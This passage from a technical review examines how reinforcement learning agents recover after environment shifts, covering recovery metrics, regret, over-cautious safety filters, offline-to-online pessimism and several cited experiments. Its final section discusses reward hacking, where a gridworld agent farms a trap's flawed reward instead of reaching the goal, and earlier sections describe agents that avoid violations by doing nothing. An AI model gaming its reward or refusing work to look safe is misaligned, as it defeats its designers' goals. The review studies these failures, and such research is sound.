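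The recovery times are harder to trust. After the change in dynamics, PPO had the shortest mean recovery time of the three algorithms but also the lowest score, ending the window at a success rate of 0.404 while DQN reached 0.912. One reason is that runs needing no recovery count as 0, including runs that did badly before the shift and no worse afterwards. A2C's mean of exactly 90 could come from three runs recorded as 150 and two as 0, in which case no run fell and then recovered. The recovery target also distorts the times. Before the shift, success rates averaged about 0.73 for PPO and 0.81 for A2C, both below the target, so an average run of either algorithm had to do better than it had before the shift to count as recovered.

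Smoothing also limits the immediate impact that can be measured, since a success rate averaged over 50 episodes can change by at most 0.02 with each new episode. DQN's immediate impact after the change in starting positions was only −0.020, but this was the largest drop the measure could register, because a failure replaced an earlier success in all five runs. Immediate impact is better measured on many separate test episodes with learning switched off. Smoothing lengthens measured recovery times too. If an agent that always succeeded before the shift fails 20 times in a row after it and then succeeds every time, its smoothed success rate falls to 0.60, stays there until the failures begin to leave the average, and reaches 0.90 only at episode 65.

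### What should count as recovered?

Recovery is often defined as a return to the old level of performance. *Tracking Drift* (2026) measures the share of total training steps that an agent needs to return to its performance level from before each abrupt change. Its method, which adjusts how much the agent explores as the environment drifts, cut this share from about 14.0% to 7.7% for Soft Actor-Critic, averaged over 12 tasks.

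The old level is a poor target if the new environment allows less reward. Suppose crossing the market square used to earn the delivery robot 6 points and now earns 0, while the ring road still earns 3. A robot that immediately switches to the ring road does as well as possible, but by the old standard it never recovers. Reward shifts cause the same problem even when good behaviour doesn't change. In the gridworld, Wibowo and colleagues raised the cost of each move from 0.0001 to 0.1 and cut the reward for reaching the goal from 10 to 1. A successful trip of twenty steps that earned almost 10 before the shift earns about −1 after it. They avoided this problem by measuring success rate instead of return.

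A recovery target set before the shift can also be too easy. In *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) trained agents on data from an 8 × 8 gridworld with lava, where the agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. They then tested the agents with slipping reduced to 15%, which made shorter, riskier paths more attractive. An agent trained using Conservative Q-Learning with a strong penalty kept to a longer path that was common in its data. Less slipping should make even that path safer, so an experimenter watching for a fall in return would probably see none and record a recovery time of 0, even though the agent was too cautious for the new conditions.

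A better standard is the best return now attainable. If J_t is the agent's current return, J_low the return of some weak reference policy and J*_new the best possible return, all in the new environment, the score is

$$\frac{J_t-J_{\text{low}}}{J^*_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{low}}}.$$

In a small gridworld, the experimenter can calculate J*_new, the optimal return after the shift, exactly. In a larger environment, the experimenter can train a fresh agent there for a long time and use its return instead, though this may fall short of the true optimum.

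### Regret and the drop at a switch

Cumulative regret avoids the need for a target. It adds up the gap between the best attainable return V*_k in each episode k and the return V_k that the agent's policy earns:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*_k-V_k\big).$$

Dynamic regret is the total gap between an agent's return and the best attainable return, which can change with the environment. Suppose the best return after a shift is 1 per episode and the target is 0.9. One agent earns 0.5 for 100 episodes and then 1. Another earns 0.92 for 2,000 episodes. The second meets the target immediately, but its regret after 2,000 episodes is 160, compared with 50 for the first. An over-cautious agent can behave like the second, settling early on a safe option that is slightly worse than the best one.

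The slope of a regret curve gives the current loss per episode. In *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a gridworld changed from one room to two at episode 25,000. All the methods had high regret for about the next 5,000 episodes, then settled on an optimal policy. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ways of discarding old learning by their total regret. Its adaptive partial restarts cut dynamic regret by 45% in one environment with abrupt changes and by 74% in another, relative to an existing restart method. Total regret combines the size of a loss with its duration, so a lower total does not show which of the two improved. Regret also includes reward lost to useful exploration.

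Convergence speed has a similar weakness when reported alone. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) defines "adaptive efficiency" as the number of interactions an agent needs to converge after a change, and reports the performance it converges to separately. A robot that settled on the ring road after three trips would be highly efficient by the first measure, even if the square was the better choice.

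Comparing performance just before and just after a switch can also mislead. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sequences of 20 related gridworlds, with 100 episodes in each. Their measure, Δ-performance, is the average return over the first 20 episodes in a new world minus the average over the last 20 in the previous one. They varied a penalty that discourages the agent from tailoring its actions closely to each state. The penalty favors simple policies rather than well-known actions, so the experiment is evidence about the measure and not about pessimism.

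With a weak penalty, performance fell sharply at each switch. Strengthening the penalty moved the difference toward zero and eventually made it positive, but it also steadily lowered the final return in each world. Wu and Sims explain that strongly penalised agents learned so slowly that their returns were still rising across the switch. A positive difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent adapted well. For example, an agent whose return goes from 8 to 3 and back to 8 has a difference of −5, while one whose return rises slowly from 1 to 2 has a difference of +1, although it does worse throughout.

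### Looking for over-caution

Slow recovery can come from over-caution, but also from an agent's confidence in its old beliefs, too little exploration or a harder task. None of the three gridworld algorithms subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, yet DQN took a mean of 131 episodes, out of a maximum of 150, to recover after the change in starting positions. Attributing slow recovery to conservatism requires evidence that the agent rejected actions that would have earned more reward.

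One way to detect over-caution is to compare an agent's estimated value with its realised return. If the agent regularly earns more than its value estimates predict, those estimates are too low. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, reports that Conservative Q-Learning tends to underestimate values excessively. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) makes a related comparison for a four-legged robot trained inside a learned model of its environment, between the return in that model and the return in simulation. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. Raising the penalty weight λ narrowed the gap between the two returns.

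A small gap between estimated and actual rewards means that the values of the chosen actions are accurate, but it is little evidence about the rejected ones. If the delivery robot expects 3 points from the ring road and gets 3, there is no gap, but if the square is still worth 6, the robot earns 3 fewer points per trip than it could. Conversely, low estimates do no harm if they are all too low by the same amount.

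Over-caution can be measured more directly by counting how often the agent avoids good but uncertain actions. In a simulator, one can save a state, try both the action with the highest penalised score and the action with the highest average estimate, and compare the returns. The results should include how often the penalty changed the choice and the rejected action did better, and how much return was lost in those cases.

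Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured something close to over-caution in safety filters. A planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze that contained a block, visible only in the camera images. Before each action, a filter computed a risk score from a compressed representation of the scene and replaced the action with braking if the score was too high. Any filter can reject fewer safe actions by accepting more dangerous ones, so they set every filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions and then compared how many safe ones it rejected. Two filters whose representations were learned mainly by predicting the next scene rejected 30% and 32% of safe actions, while a filter with its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, rejected 16%.

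The extra refusals came largely from information missing from the representation. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter that used the planner's representation gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with its own encoder distinguished them in 86% of pairs. If a filter represents two situations identically, no threshold will let it refuse the dangerous one and accept the safe one. Lowering λ would reduce this kind of over-caution only by allowing more accidents, so fixing it requires a better representation. The experiment measures caution but not recovery, because the maze's rules did not change.

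Counting safety interventions is easier, because the experimenter does not need to know which refused actions were safe. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of steps on which the filter changes the action by more than a small amount, and reports it alongside return and the violation rate. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, ordinary Soft Actor-Critic earned a return of 88.5 and violated the safety limit on 23% of steps. With the filter, it earned 88.6 and had no violations. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves more generally that training with a sufficiently permissive safety filter does not lower the performance the agent eventually reaches.

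It also matters which actions a filter rejects. In the maze, a reference filter given the block's exact position rejected 26% of safe actions in the recorded data, compared with 30% for the filter using the planner's representation. The planner reached 74% of the reachable goals with the reference filter but only 39% with the other filter. A count of interventions would miss most of that difference. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) reports interventions and returns together, which helps show whether interventions have become rare because the agent has learned to propose safe actions or because it has stopped trying to do the task.

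### Switching off the penalty

Over-caution could be tested by comparing an agent's return with and without its penalty, though this idea is reasoned from the penalised score and is not an established test. Some time after a shift, an experimenter freezes a copy of the agent so that it cannot learn, then runs it from a fixed set of starting states, first with its usual λ and then with λ = 0. If return is higher with λ = 0, the agent already had the knowledge to do better and the penalty was lowering its return.

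For the robot with estimates of 0, 6 and 12 for the square, removing the penalty raises the square's score from 0 to 6, above the ring road's 3. If a crossing is actually worth 6, the robot gains 3 points on its next trip. If its estimates were instead 0, 2 and 4, the average would be 2, and the robot would stay on the ring road even without a penalty. It might still be missing a good route, but removing the penalty would not reveal it.

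The penalty may still have caused that second result, because the estimates may be poor after it kept the robot away from the square for the past month. One test is to let one copy of the agent continue learning with λ = 0 and another with its usual λ, giving both the same amount of exploration. If the first improves sooner, the penalty was slowing the collection of useful data.

| Situation | Penalty removed, learning off | Penalty removed, learning on |
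|---|---|---|
| The penalty outweighs a correct estimate | Return rises at once | Return stays high |
| The penalty has kept useful data away | Little change | Return rises sooner than with the penalty |
| Confident old beliefs dominate | Little change | Recovery is slow with or without the penalty |
| The penalty blocks an overestimated action | Return falls | Return falls until bad results correct the estimate |
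| The new environment simply pays less | Little change | Little change; return is already near the new maximum |

These causes can occur together, and real results will be less clear. The test also needs a simulator or another setting where a bad action does little damage.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, ran a test similar to the first, but without a shift. They froze a learned model of the environment and changed only how strongly the planner penalised disagreement among the model's random predictions. Each setting had 100 matched seeds of 50 episodes. In a two-room navigation task, the strongest penalty lowered the success rate by 13.4 percentage points compared with no penalty. In a task that required moving a simulated arm to a target, the same penalty raised it by 3.3 points. Removing the penalty would therefore have improved navigation immediately,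 without further learning, but worsened performance on the arm task.

Zhang and colleagues also tested missing knowledge by removing all training episodes that entered one corner of the two-room environment, then setting goals inside that corner. The frozen planner succeeded 37.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% for a model trained with the same amount of data removed at random. Letting the model learn from new experience raised success to 56.0%. Updates with shuffled prediction targets reached only 46.4%, so part of the gain came from learning what follows each action. Penalising disagreement without further learning did not reliably restore the lost performance.

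The diagnostic does not work on agents that apply the penalty only in their learning targets. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) describes one such agent and reports that adding the same penalty while acting brought no improvement on four simulated humanoid tasks. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by training one network to estimate values at every level of conservatism, so that the level can change later without retraining. In the gridworld with less slipping, their agent became less conservative based on what it observed over ten trial runs, and it found the better path, which a strongly penalised Conservative Q-Learning agent did not find.

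### When few violations mean little work

An agent can avoid violations by doing nothing. A delivery robot that never leaves the depot has no collisions, so counting only collisions would rank it as the safest robot.

In experiments, some methods limit safety violations but often fail the task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares several methods on a task where a simulated car must press buttons without touching hazards. One method, VICRL, cut the safety cost by 88% compared with an unconstrained agent, but its reward fell to −14.12 and it failed the task. When the car had to push an object, VICRL failed again, with a reward of −9.05, although its safety cost was almost the same as that of the paper's own method (55.8 against 57.2). In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the two filters that refused most often allowed wall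 contacts in 1% of episodes or fewer. But in 61% and 68% of the episodes where the goal was reachable, they left the ball short of it without any wall contact.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows how training can produce such inactivity. Constrained Policy Optimization, a common safe-learning algorithm, switches to reducing expected safety violations as fast as possible whenever it cannot find a nearby policy that meets the safety limit. In the paper's small example, the agent can earn its reward only by passing through a state where one action is safe and the other sometimes causes a violation. The ideal policy enters that state and takes the safe action. But until the agent has fully learned the safe action, entering more often raises expected violations, so the algorithm never increases the probability of entering. An agent that starts out entering in 10% of episodes can earn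 at most 10% of the best return, however long it trains.

A violation count should therefore be reported with the number of completed tasks and the share of episodes in which the agent stopped. Inactivity also makes the safety record less informative. If the robot crosses the square only twice after the works, without a collision, that is weak evidence that the square is safe. Even if one crossing in ten now ended in a collision, the robot would have an 81% chance of making both crossings without one.

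## Does pessimism learned from old data slow later learning?

In offline-to-online learning, engineers might train the delivery robot conservatively on a year of human drivers' logs, then let it keep learning as it drives. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that in most such experiments the environment stays the same and only the data change. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, this is a gap in coverage, not a distribution shift. The experiments below also keep the environment the same, except the last ones, which alter gravity, friction and rewards.

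In the unaltered environments, leftover pessimism often slowed later learning. Yet some agents that dropped it abruptly lost most of what they had learned.

### How an agent unlearns a good policy

Suppose a state has one good action, truly worth 100, which conservative training has valued at 20. All the other actions have even lower estimates, so the agent picks the good one and does well. Then it explores, tries a poor action and earns 40. Training raises the poor action's estimate toward 40, past the good action's 20, and the agent switches. Its reward falls from 100 to 40. The low estimates did no harm while the good action's was still the highest, but new experience corrected the poor action's estimate first.

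The loss ends once the good action's estimate passes 40. Suppose each new trial moves that estimate a tenth of the way to its true value, and exploration tries the good action on one step in twenty. The estimate climbs from 20 to 28, then 35.2, then 41.7, which takes three trials, or about 60 steps. The agent loses 60 in reward on nearly every one of those steps. Here the agent takes up an unfamiliar action too readily because pessimism has made the familiar one look poor, whereas in the avoidance loop a penalty keeps the agent away from unfamiliar actions.

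This might rarely happen with a simple table of values. The agent starts out choosing the good action most often, so that action's estimated value should rise first. But robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, and a neural network estimates the values. The agent hardly ever repeats exactly the same action, and training on new results can raise a false peak in the value function over worse actions.

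In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) traced the unlearning of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) to such peaks. In their diagnostic task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it, with a distractor nearby. Four offline methods all began the online phase with a normalised return of about 0.5. Three then improved slowly, but CQL first got worse and needed a long stretch of online experience to regain its old level. Its average Q-value jumped when online learning began, and its performance recovered as its Q-values moved into the true range. That timing fits the explanation, but it cannot show on its own that the low values caused the drop, and changing the values is a better test of this.

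### A floor under the estimates

Cal-QL, their method, keeps CQL's pessimism but stops it from pushing estimates below the value of a reference policy μ. This is normally the policy that produced the data, whose value the method can read off from the rewards that followed each recorded state. Nakamoto and colleagues call a Q-function calibrated if, in every state in the dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\ge V^{\mu}(s).$$

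To approach this condition, they change one part of CQL's penalty, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)].$$

Once Q(s, a) drops below V^μ(s), the maximum no longer depends on it, so the penalty stops pushing it down. If the reference policy in the example averages 60, the good action's estimate stays around 60 or higher, and a result of 40 does not overtake it. If the reference policy averaged only 30, the penalty could push the estimate below 40.

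The paper's analysis splits the regret of each round k in two:

$$V^*-V^{\pi_k}=\big[V^*-\max_a Q_k\big]+\big[\max_a Q_k-V^{\pi_k}\big].$$

Before the agent explores, the best possible value is 100, the highest estimate is 20 and the policy's return is 100. The left-hand bracket (best possible value minus highest estimate) is 80 and the right-hand bracket (highest estimate minus the policy's return) is −80, so the regret is zero. After the switch, the highest estimate and the policy's return are both 40, so the brackets are 60 and 0 and the regret is 60. Pessimism limits the right-hand bracket, which measures overestimation, and calibration limits the left-hand one.

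Nakamoto and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks: mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand, and the pick-and-place task. Scores in the table are out of 100, and the worst possible regret is 1.

| Method | Average score before online learning | Average score after | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL offline, then Soft Actor-Critic with no CQL penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |

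Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the 11 tasks. Since it differs from CQL only in the floor, this is good evidence that excessively low values waste online experience. But the penalty evidently also helped in the two large mazes, because dropping it altogether (bottom row) made the agent's score fall from 36 and 21 to zero. Dropping it worked in the two medium-sized mazes, where the agent reached 98.

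How much the floor helps depends on the old data. For one test, the researchers built a narrow maze dataset in which a scripted controller always walked from the same start to the same goal. CQL's values were far too low, and its performance dropped when online learning began and never recovered. Cal-QL showed no drop. With a diverse dataset from a maze of the same size, the two methods performed alike, and the floor rarely applied. The dip can therefore be temporary or lasting, and it may not appear at all where the data cover the environment well.

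### What the pessimism was protecting

Two years before Cal-QL, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) published evidence in favour of pessimism in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*. They took a policy that CQL had trained for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and paired it with either CQL's own value function or one that estimated the policy's value from data without a pessimistic penalty. Both pairs then learned online with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic.

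When the old data came from random behaviour, the agents with and without pessimistic values did about equally well. When it came from a mixture of moderate and expert policies, the agent without pessimistic values lost its good initial policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its value function overrating actions missing from the data once the robot reached new states. Random behaviour covers many actions, so a value function trained on it makes fewer of these errors.

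In both this failure and CQL's unlearning, a bad action comes to outrank a good one, which can happen because the bad action's value estimate is too high or the good action's is too low. Pessimism helps as long as it lowers the estimates of unfamiliar actions relative to familiar ones, but it backfires when it lowers the estimates of familiar actions so far that any modest new result exceeds them.

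Lee and colleagues concluded that an agent should start out pessimistic and become less so gradually. Their method trains several CQL agents, five for the running and walking tasks, and averages their value estimates. The pessimism comes from training each agent with CQL, not from subtracting a penalty for disagreement, as the score for the market square does. The ensemble then learns online without the CQL penalty, so new data can reduce the pessimism.

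The other half of the method, balanced replay, decides which data the agent trains on. In a trial on moderate-quality HalfCheetah data, an agent that trained only on its new experience saw its return fall from about 4,500 to below 3,000. Sampling evenly from old and new data together prevented the fall but made learning slow, because the old data swamped the new. Balanced replay instead samples each transition with a probability proportional to

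$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)},$$

the ratio of how often it occurs in online data to how often it occurs in offline data. The agent thus keeps reusing old experience that resembles what it now does.

On most of the locomotion tasks, Lee and colleagues' combined method learned faster and performed better by the end than its competitors. Two of the competitors, AWAC and a version of BCQ, kept their offline restrictions during online learning. They were competitive when the old data included expert behaviour, but with random data they did worse than an agent that learned from scratch. Because they differ from the combined method in more than their pessimism, this result suggests, but doesn't establish, that keeping the pessimism hurts later learning.

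### Dropping the penalty after a warm-up

By the end of 2024, researchers were asking whether an agent needed its old data at all. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) use "unlearning" for a drop in performance at the start of online learning from which the agent may recover, and "forgetting" for one from which recovery becomes nearly impossible. On a kitchen task without the old data, CQL's success rate fell to almost zero and stayed there. Cal-QL's success rate dropped and recovered, but hardly improved on its starting level.

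In Zhou and colleagues' explanation, values fall too low, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues saw them jump up. Suppose a good action gives no immediate reward and leads to an unfamiliar state worth 100, which pessimistic training has valued at 20. The action's training target depends on the next state's estimate, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the target is about 20, and the action's own estimate sinks. Earlier states then train toward that lower estimate, and their values sink in turn. If the agent also keeps CQL's penalty, estimates for untried actions keep falling. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral", and in their experiments the policy had already deteriorated by the time the values recovered.

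Warm-Start RL (WSRL), the proposed remedy, freezes the pretrained policy for the first 5,000 online steps and uses it only to collect data. It then trains the policy and ten value networks with Soft Actor-Critic, using four updates per step and no CQL penalty. Soft Actor-Critic normally uses the lower of its value estimates, so mild pessimism probably remains.

WSRL still dipped at the start, but it recovered quickly and generally learned faster than CQL and Cal-QL, whether or not those methods kept the old data. The most relevant comparison gave Cal-QL the same pretrained networks and the same number of warm-up steps. It learned much more slowly than Soft Actor-Critic, which suggests that continuing a pessimistic penalty online itself slowed learning. Leaving out the warm-up made WSRL worse or much more erratic in three environments. On a real robot arm fitting pegs into holes, WSRL improved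 from 13 to 20 successes in 20 attempts after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up.

But a pretrained policy is not always worth preserving. In Li, Ni and colleagues' experiments, WSRL was compared with an agent that started from scratch with the old data. WSRL easily won in a large maze but lost badly when a robot hand had to move an object. They predicted that an agent should stay close to either its pretrained policy or the behaviour in its dataset, whichever is better. Results agreed with this prediction in 45 of 63 settings and were the opposite in three. An agent can therefore learn slowly because it stays close to a weak policy, even if its value estimates are sound.

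### Are the low values really to blame?

*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of the pessimistic penalty and the old data separately, whereas earlier work had often changed both together. In the first experiment, CQL agents learned online without old data. Those trained without the CQL penalty finished at least as well as those trained with it on all four tasks, and better on some. The second experiment kept the penalty and varied the data. Agents that stopped training on old data often collapsed at the start, except on a door-opening task, where the agent had rarely succeeded before.

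In these experiments, the penalty mainly limited final performance, while the missing data caused the early collapse. Cho and colleagues also tried longer warm-ups, different strengths of Cal-QL's penalty, and an extra term that slowed changes in the value function, but none of these reliably prevented a collapse. Measures of error in the value estimates did not reliably predict a collapse either, though that check used only three runs per setting. Low values are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for agents that discard their old data, but Cho and colleagues do not rule them out as a contributing cause.

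The paper's own method, ANCHOR, acts mostly on the policy, penalising departures from the pretrained policy early on and removing that penalty over time. For the values, it keeps either a weak CQL penalty or none, and none worked best in four of the six main tasks. After 400,000 online steps, its average success rate was 0.957, compared with 0.842 for WSRL, 0.692 for Cal-QL and 0.617 for CQL. None of these agents could use old data online. WSRL is designed to run that way, but Cal-QL normally trains on a mixture of old and new data, so the comparison puts Cal-QL at a disadvantage.

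A more drastic response is to discard the old value network. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrain a policy purely by imitation, then add a new value network and briefly warm up on the old data. This matched or improved on the usual approach across five groups of manipulation tasks. In one puzzle domain, the final success rate was about 0.7, compared with less than 0.4 when the same base algorithm kept its old value network. On a difficult block-moving task, the new network's values rose quickly during online training, while the old network's stayed low.

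The base algorithms contain no explicit pessimistic penalty. The paper attributes the low inherited values to datasets full of failed attempts, whose poor returns spread backwards through the estimates. Its offline policy training also differs, since the policy learns by imitation without guidance from a value network. The gains are consistent with harm from inherited pessimism, but they do not measure that harm separately.

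### When the task itself is new

In all of this work, the agent keeps practising the task it trained for. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changes the task. Many agents that plan with a learned model of the environment train on r̂ − λu, where r̂ is the reward the model predicts and u measures the model's uncertainty. Training this way fixes λ before the agent has seen the new task. The paper's method, HiP3 (Hierarchical Pareto Policy Pool), postpones the choice of λ.

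HiP3 treats a high predicted reward and a low uncertainty as separate goals. It converts uncertainty into a score,

$$\hat u=e^{-u/1.5},$$

which is 1 when the model has no uncertainty and about 0.37 when u is 1.5. Offline, it trains a pool of up to 100 policies that strike different balances between the two goals. To get this spread, it aims groups of policies at five target ratios of reward to certainty, then nudges each target slightly and trains further. The uncertainty u is the largest standard deviation that any of five models predicts for the next state and reward. A figure of that kind also takes in the environment's own randomness, so HiP3's pessimism is not purely a response to epistemic uncertainty.

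When the online task begins, HiP3 runs each policy once and keeps the best five. At every step, a selector chooses which of the five acts in the current state. It favours policies that have earned good rewards in similar states, and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried there. Only the policy that acts receives further training.

The main tests use three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. In the same-task design, nothing changes between the offline data and online learning. For the novel tasks, the researchers raised gravity from 9.8 to 11.5, increased friction by 20%, cut the reward for moving forward by 15%, raised the penalty for using the motors and set new noise levels. These changes affect both dynamics and reward, but because the researchers made them all at once, the results don't show which of them mattered.

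Averaged over 12 datasets, HiP3 scored 88.6 on the same tasks and 77.3 on the novel ones. Cal-QL averaged 65.7 and 44.3, and CQL averaged 41.6 and 29.2. MBPO, which learns a model and a policy from scratch, outscored both Cal-QL and CQL, with 71.9 and 59.4. On six harder versions, with gravity at 13.5, HiP3 averaged 66.1 and WSRL 52.9. These methods differ in many ways besides pessimism, so their scores are weak evidence about its effect.

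A smaller experiment comes closer to testing this. From each pool, the researchers took one optimistic policy, with a high predicted reward, and one pessimistic policy, with low uncertainty. They picked both before seeing the online task, then trained each separately for 100,000 steps with the same online procedure and no selector. In the table, "replay" data are everything an earlier agent stored while training to a moderate level of performance.

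| Robot and old data | Same task: optimistic | Same task: pessimistic | Novel task: optimistic | Novel task: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, replay | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |

The pessimistic policy did better on every unchanged task and worse on every novel one. In the paper's interpretation, pessimism keeps an agent in regions its data describe well, which helps until the environment changes, whereas optimism helps it explore. This is the most direct evidence here that a pessimistic start can handicap an agent in a changed environment.

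This evidence has weak points. One of the four novel-task gaps is only 1.5 points, and the table reports no variation between runs. On three of the four datasets, the optimistic policy also scored higher on the novel task than on the original one, although the changes were meant to make the task harder. Better exploration does not obviously explain this, and chance differences between runs may have contributed. The scores are also final ones, so they do not show whether the pessimistic policies were still catching up after 100,000 steps or had settled at a lower level.

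### How long HiP3 takes to recover

HiP3's score drops when online learning begins, as it did with earlier methods. The researchers timed the recovery of 24 runs, three for each combination of robot, dataset and design. They counted a run as recovered at the first checkpoint after the drop where its score had returned to its level before online learning. The median recovery time was 12,000 steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps, and all 24 within 38,000.

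| Robot and old data | Same task: median steps (range) | Novel task: median steps (range) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 8,000 (7,000–9,000) | 7,000 (6,000–10,000) |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 11,000 (7,000–18,000) | 9,000 (7,000–12,000) |
| Hopper, random | 24,000 (15,000–31,000) | 26,000 (13,000–38,000) |
| Hopper, replay | 18,000 (12,000–28,000) | 17,000 (10,000–24,000) |

Changing the robot made a large difference to these times. Changing the environment made almost none, but it did deepen the dips. HiP3's average drop was 12.7 on the novel tasks and 7.9 on the same tasks, and Cal-QL's was 13.4 and 3.4, respectively.

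The recovery target is easy to reach, which may be why the times are so similar. On the novel Hopper task with random data, HiP3 started below 30, fell to 11.2 and eventually reached 95.2. A run on that task counted as recovered once it regained its poor starting score, long before it had learned to move well under the new conditions. The recovery times also leave out the trial runs that HiP3 uses to choose its five policies. Testing up to 100 policies for up to 500 steps each could add as many as 50,000 steps of interaction, several times the median recovery time.

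These 24 runs do not isolate the effect of pessimism. All of them used the whole method, including its pool of policies, selector and learned model, and the researchers did not repeat them with more or less pessimism. The selector could cause a dip just by trying its weaker policies. The comparison of optimistic and pessimistic policies does vary pessimism, but it gives no recovery times. Testing whether pessimism learned from old data delays recovery after a real change would require timing those two kinds of policy separately, in both the original and the altered environments.

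## What does changing the strength of the penalty reveal?

Comparing one optimistic policy with one pessimistic policy leaves out every degree of caution in between. In a parameter sweep, an experimenter trains the same agent several times, changing only the penalty strength λ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a small sweep for UARD, a method meant to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score from a flawed reward without doing what its designers wanted.

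### Dividing by the uncertainty

UARD scores an action by

$$J(s,a)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda U(s,a)},\qquad U=\tfrac12\sigma_m+\tfrac12\sigma_h.$$

Here μ is the average of five value estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the rewards that three simulated human annotators give the same action. This is the reciprocal penalty. Unlike subtraction, it never turns a positive average into a negative score.

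Suppose the delivery robot used this formula, with U as the spread of its three estimates. Before the works, the market square had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so at λ = 1 it scores 6/(1 + 2) = 2. The ring road scores 3, and the robot avoids the square even though nothing has changed yet. Under the linear penalty at λ = 1, it still chose the square. If the alternative has a certain value c above zero, the agent picks the uncertain action only when

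$$\lambda<\frac{\mu-c}{U}\ \text{(linear)},\qquad \lambda<\frac{\mu-c}{c\,U}\ \text{(reciprocal)}.$$

With c = 3, a λ of 0.5 in the reciprocal formula makes the agent as cautious as a λ of 1.5 in the linear one. Values of λ from papers that use different formulas are therefore not comparable.

### Traps in a grid

Singha's main test is a 6 × 6 grid. Reaching the goal adds 10 points, each step subtracts 0.1, and an episode lasts at most 40 steps. A trap adds 4 points on every visit, although the designers' true objective penalises it. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, stepping on and off the trap indefinitely is worth about 40 points, so an agent that maximises the stated reward should ignore the goal. Ordinary Q-learning ended training with about 16 trap visits per episode, while UARD with λ = 2 ended with almost none.

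The experiment's design strengthens the uncertainty signal at traps. One annotator's rewards are much noisier there than elsewhere, so σ_h stays high however long the agent trains. It rose to about 1.25, which at λ = 2 divides the trap's value by about 2.25. That leaves about 18 points, still more than the goal offers. Annotator disagreement alone should therefore not keep the agent away, and a version with only that signal did make 9 visits per episode. A version with only ensemble disagreement made 4, perhaps partly because the avoidance loop kept the ensemble short of data about the trap. If so, the loop was useful in this grid, where the designers wanted the agent to avoid the trap.

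Adding a different kind of caution did not help. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, Conservative Q-Learning made 4,367 trap visits over the last 100 episodes, slightly more than an ordinary deep Q-network. It penalizes actions that are missing from the data, and the data contained many trap visits.

Singha describes the effect of λ in words: the agent occasionally went back to the trap when λ was below 2, reliably avoided it at 5, and explored too little and finished with lower returns above 10. The experimental setup lists only runs at 1, 2 and 5, and the paper gives no returns for the higher settings, so it is unclear at what point caution starts to do more harm than good.

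The UARD agent collects little reward for about 400 episodes, then its learning curve rises sharply, a pattern Singha calls "verification delay". According to Singha, the penalty suppresses every reward until the ensemble agrees about the route to the goal. If so, a larger λ should lengthen the delay, but Singha does not report when the rise came at other values of λ. Random exploration also falls from 100% of actions at the start to about 13% by episode 400, which would improve later returns under any penalty.

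### Did the agent reach the goal?

The reported returns cast doubt on the delay itself. UARD's average true return at episode 500 is −4.0, exactly what an agent would earn over forty steps at −0.1 each if it avoided the trap but never reached the goal. Singha also writes that the true return settled near −4.0 after about 200 episodes, which is inconsistent with the agent starting to reach the goal at episode 400.

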